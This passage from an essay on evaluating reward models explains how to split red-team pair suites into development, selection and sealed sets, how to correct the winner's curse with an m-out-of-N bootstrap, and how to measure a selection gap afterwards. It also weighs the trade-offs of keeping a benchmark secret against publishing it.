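| Selection | 400 | Two candidates disagreeing on 10% of pairs | 3.1 to 7.5 points |
| Sealed suite | 300 | New and old reward models disagreeing on 20% of pairs | 5.1 to 12.3 points |

The lower figure in each range applies if the differences between two candidates are independent from pair to pair, and the higher one applies if they have a correlation of 0.1 within families. A real difference equal to the figure would go undetected half the time. The development part only has to reveal large changes, such as a repair that lifts one family from 50% to 90%, so its low sensitivity is acceptable. The selection part will rarely distinguish neighbouring checkpoints, so the tie rule will decide many rounds.

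With six families reserved for development, the team can divide the other 14 differently:

| Selection families | Sealed families | Gap needed on the selection set | Standard error of the sealed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 4.4 to 10.7 points | 7.1 points |
| 6 | 8 | 3.6 to 8.7 points | 7.9 points |
| 8 | 6 | 3.1 to 7.5 points | 9.1 points |
| 10 | 4 | 2.8 to 6.7 points | 11.2 points |
| 14 | 0 | 2.3 to 5.7 points | no sealed score |

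The last column uses the formula for grouped pairs, with 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.3 within families. With six sealed families, a 95% interval for accuracy on new kinds of attack would extend about 23 points either way, after allowing for how poorly the spread between families can be estimated from only six. The same 300 pairs measure accuracy on those particular six families to within about four points. A sealed score can therefore be very imprecise even when it is free of selection bias. If the team could spread its 300 sealed pairs over 60 families of five, the standard error for new attacks would fall from 9.1 to 3.4 points.

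A team that can't write more pairs should still keep the sealed suite, even though its estimate is rough and its pairs could be used for selection. Suppose the team chooses among 20 candidates whose population accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Moving the six sealed families into the selection set would raise the winner's expected accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Without a sealed suite, the team would have to report the winner's selection score, which the winner's curse alone would make 0.8 to 3.1 points too high.

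A team might prefer to split each of the 14 unsealed families in half, with 25 pairs for development and 25 for selection. The selection set would then cover 14 families instead of eight and rank candidates more precisely. But developers would have read errors from all 14 families, so a fix that works only on those families would get full credit in the selection score. This split suits a team that mainly worries about known attacks.

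### Correcting the winning score

If a team has no sealed suite, it can estimate the winner's curse from the scores it already has. Xu and colleagues do this with an m-out-of-N bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new suite by resampling the old one. For 1,000 pairs, it works like this:

1. Draw m = 501 pairs at random, with replacement, keeping every candidate's result on each pair. (They set m to N^0.9, rounded down.)
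2. Find the candidate with the best score on this sample.
3. Subtract that candidate's score on the full suite from its score on the sample.
4. Repeat several thousand times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(501/1000), or 0.71, because a smaller sample exaggerates luck, and subtract the result from the winning score.

If the sample winners score 2.0 points above their own full-suite results on average, the correction is 1.4 points.

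Drawing fewer than 1,000 pairs matters when candidates are nearly tied. An ordinary bootstrap treats the small gaps in the observed scores as real, so the observed leader wins too many resamples and the correction is too small. The extra noise in a smaller sample hides those gaps. In a simulation modeled on SWE-bench Verified, the top score was 1.41 points too high on average. The m-out-of-N correction, which uses smaller samples, reduced that error to 0.21 points, while the ordinary bootstrap reduced it to 0.46.

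Xu and colleagues also tested the method on real results, picking winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the average size of the error fell from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The corrections to the full leaderboards ranged from 0.09 points on a test with 988 prompts to 3.86 points on one with 50. The method can overcorrect when one candidate is clearly best.

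For a suite made of attack families, the resampling should draw whole families. Resampling by group barely changed the correction for SWE-bench Verified, where the groups were software repositories, but raised it from 0.18 to 1.05 points on a customer-service test with only three groups of tasks.

An outsider who sees only the published winner can't run this bootstrap. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, turn the problem round and ask how many hidden variants a published lead could survive. They assume that a developer privately scored k variants and published the best, and that every variant was exactly as good as the competitor it appears to beat. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and any two variants' scores have correlation ρ, then

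chance that the best lead exceeds m = average over G of [1 − Φ((m − G) / √(1 − ρ))^k],

where G is the luck that all the leads share. The answer is the largest k for which this chance stays below 5%. A higher ρ allows more variants, because near-copies give luck fewer separate chances.

Their reference case is 27 variants, the number Meta privately tested before one Llama 4 release. Depending on ρ, 27 related variants require the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones, which raises the required lead from 1.64 standard errors to between about 2.3 and 2.8. On an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, though, 391 of 394 leads between neighbouring models from different organisations failed even the ordinary test, and the median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Hidden selection therefore matters little for most of these leads, because they were already too small to support a claim.

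The correlation also has to be calculated on the score that determines the ranking. In one family of related models, results correlated at 0.90 across all items but only at 0.46 for the ranked score. The ranked score gave two tests equal weight, although the smaller test had 9% of the items and produced 91% of the random variation. A suite score has the same problem if it gives equal weight to attack families of different sizes. A team with a full log can calculate ρ and k instead of guessing them.

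### Why these corrections miss adaptive design

A bootstrap resamples the pairs but keeps the candidates fixed. With different pairs, the developer would have seen different results and trained different candidates, which resampling cannot recreate. Yang and Chen explicitly exclude candidates developed from benchmark feedback, and Xu and colleagues list adaptive submissions as a separate source of bias.

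A bootstrap correction can leave most of the error in place. In the earlier example of ten useless data changes, the combined model scored about 2.5 points too high. If the developer applies the bootstrap to the original and combined models, the correction is only about 0.3 points. The two models disagree on about 200 pairs, and the combined model scores higher in most resamples because its chance gains are spread over the whole suite. Including the ten separate tests would increase the correction but still leave most of the error, because the bootstrap would omit the other combinations the developer might have built.

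New pairs solve this because they had no influence on the search. SIREN, Zhang and colleagues' proposed method for adaptive benchmarking, starts after the developer has frozen a shortlist. It splits a set of new items in half, uses one half to give better finalists more weight, scores the weighted mix on the other half, and averages the results over many splits. In their tests on maths and law questions, the best finalist's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, though part of that difference came from comparing two selection rules.

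A team with several finalists could use its sealed suite this way. The result would apply to a rule that picks among the finalists at random, favoring the better ones, rather than to any one reward model. A team that wants to measure the accuracy of a particular reward model should choose that model before opening the suite.

### Secret or published?

Publishing a suite lets outsiders find mistakes in it. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) manually reviewed a public document-classification test and found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of pages. An automated check estimated an error rate of 2% to 6%, because it relied on models that had learned the same mistakes. The manual review took seven annotators about two years, an effort few teams would make for an in-house suite. Wrong labels in a red-team suite would favor candidates that shared the labelers' errors, and outsiders could not find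 those errors if the suite were kept private.

Secrecy also makes results harder to learn from. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, point out that outsiders can't tell why a score on a closed benchmark changed, and that developers can still test many versions privately and report the best. They propose keeping tasks secret only until developers have frozen their submissions. The organisers would publish a digital fingerprint of the encrypted tasks beforehand, to prove that nobody altered them, and release the tasks and scoring code afterwards. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) distinguishes publishing a test's items, which helps people train for it, from publishing its procedure, which helps others judge it. A reward-model team could follow both papers by publishing its recipe, labelling rules and query count at the start, and the sealed pairs once it has used them.

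Keeping parts of the suite secret from developers prevents them from diagnosing failures there. Under the plan above, developers read errors from only six families. If a candidate accepts invented court cases and that family is in the selection set, they will see that the candidate lost but not why. When a sealed suite reveals a serious fault, the team should repair the fault anyway and accept that the suite is no longer sealed.

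A secret suite can also measure something slightly different from the public one. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. Each benchmark rewarded a mixture of six abilities, developers invested partly according to their scores, and customers judged products by the abilities they needed. Making every benchmark private brought scores closer to customer satisfaction on ten benchmarks and further from it on three.

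The exceptions arose because the private versions weighted the abilities differently. For example, the private version of a clinical benchmark gave less weight to knowledge and more to reasoning, where the developers were stronger, so scores rose although the products were no better for clinicians. When the private versions kept the public weights, no consistent pattern remained. Dave and colleagues chose the weights themselves and present the result as a hypothesis, so it doesn't show how often secrecy backfires in practice. It also doesn't concern the selection gap, because the simulation has no fixed set of items to overfit.

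A reward model can score differently on two red-team suites only because they contain different proportions of each attack family. Suppose a model is right on 90% of pairs that exploit length and 60% of pairs with false citations. It scores 75% on a public suite with equal numbers of each and 81% on a secret suite in which 70% of the pairs exploit length. A developer might wrongly take the higher secret score as proof that there was no overfitting.

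### Measuring the gap in one's own pipeline

A team that has kept its query log and checkpoints can run the fresh-suite comparison described earlier even after selection is over, without training anything new. It writes new pairs using the original procedure and scores every logged candidate on them. If a model helped filter the old pairs, the team should use the same version of that model to filter the new ones. Suite results had not influenced any of the first-round candidates, so their average score can serve as the baseline, and it is steadier than the first checkpoint's score alone.

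Suppose the first-round checkpoints average 78.0% on the old pairs and 77.2% on the fresh ones, so the old pairs are 0.8 points easier. The final choice scores 86.0% on the old pairs and 82.5% on the fresh ones, a difference of 3.5 points. Subtracting the 0.8 points gives an estimated selection gap of 2.7 points.

The rest of the log helps show where the gap came from. If all 20 last-round checkpoints average 84.8% on the old pairs and 82.2% on the fresh ones, a typical checkpoint in that round was already 1.8 points too high before anyone chose among them. The excess must have come from earlier decisions, which points to adaptive overfitting. Separating adaptive overfitting exactly from the winner's curse would require the control group described earlier.

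The first-round baseline removes a difference in difficulty only if that difference affects early and late candidates equally. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a set of questions that was written to match a public benchmark and passed four statistical checks of similarity, yet some models scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions. A gap that large suggests contamination, so the team should search the training data for copies of suite items before attributing the gap to selection.

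The team can also use the log to check individual decisions, as the muscle-ultrasound audit did. It can compare each adopted change's gain on the old pairs with its gain on the fresh pairs, and find the size below which gains no longer appear on the fresh pairs. That size is a better tie margin for the next suite than one taken from a formula. A single measurement can detect only a large overall gap, so the team should repeat the measurement whenever it retires a suite.
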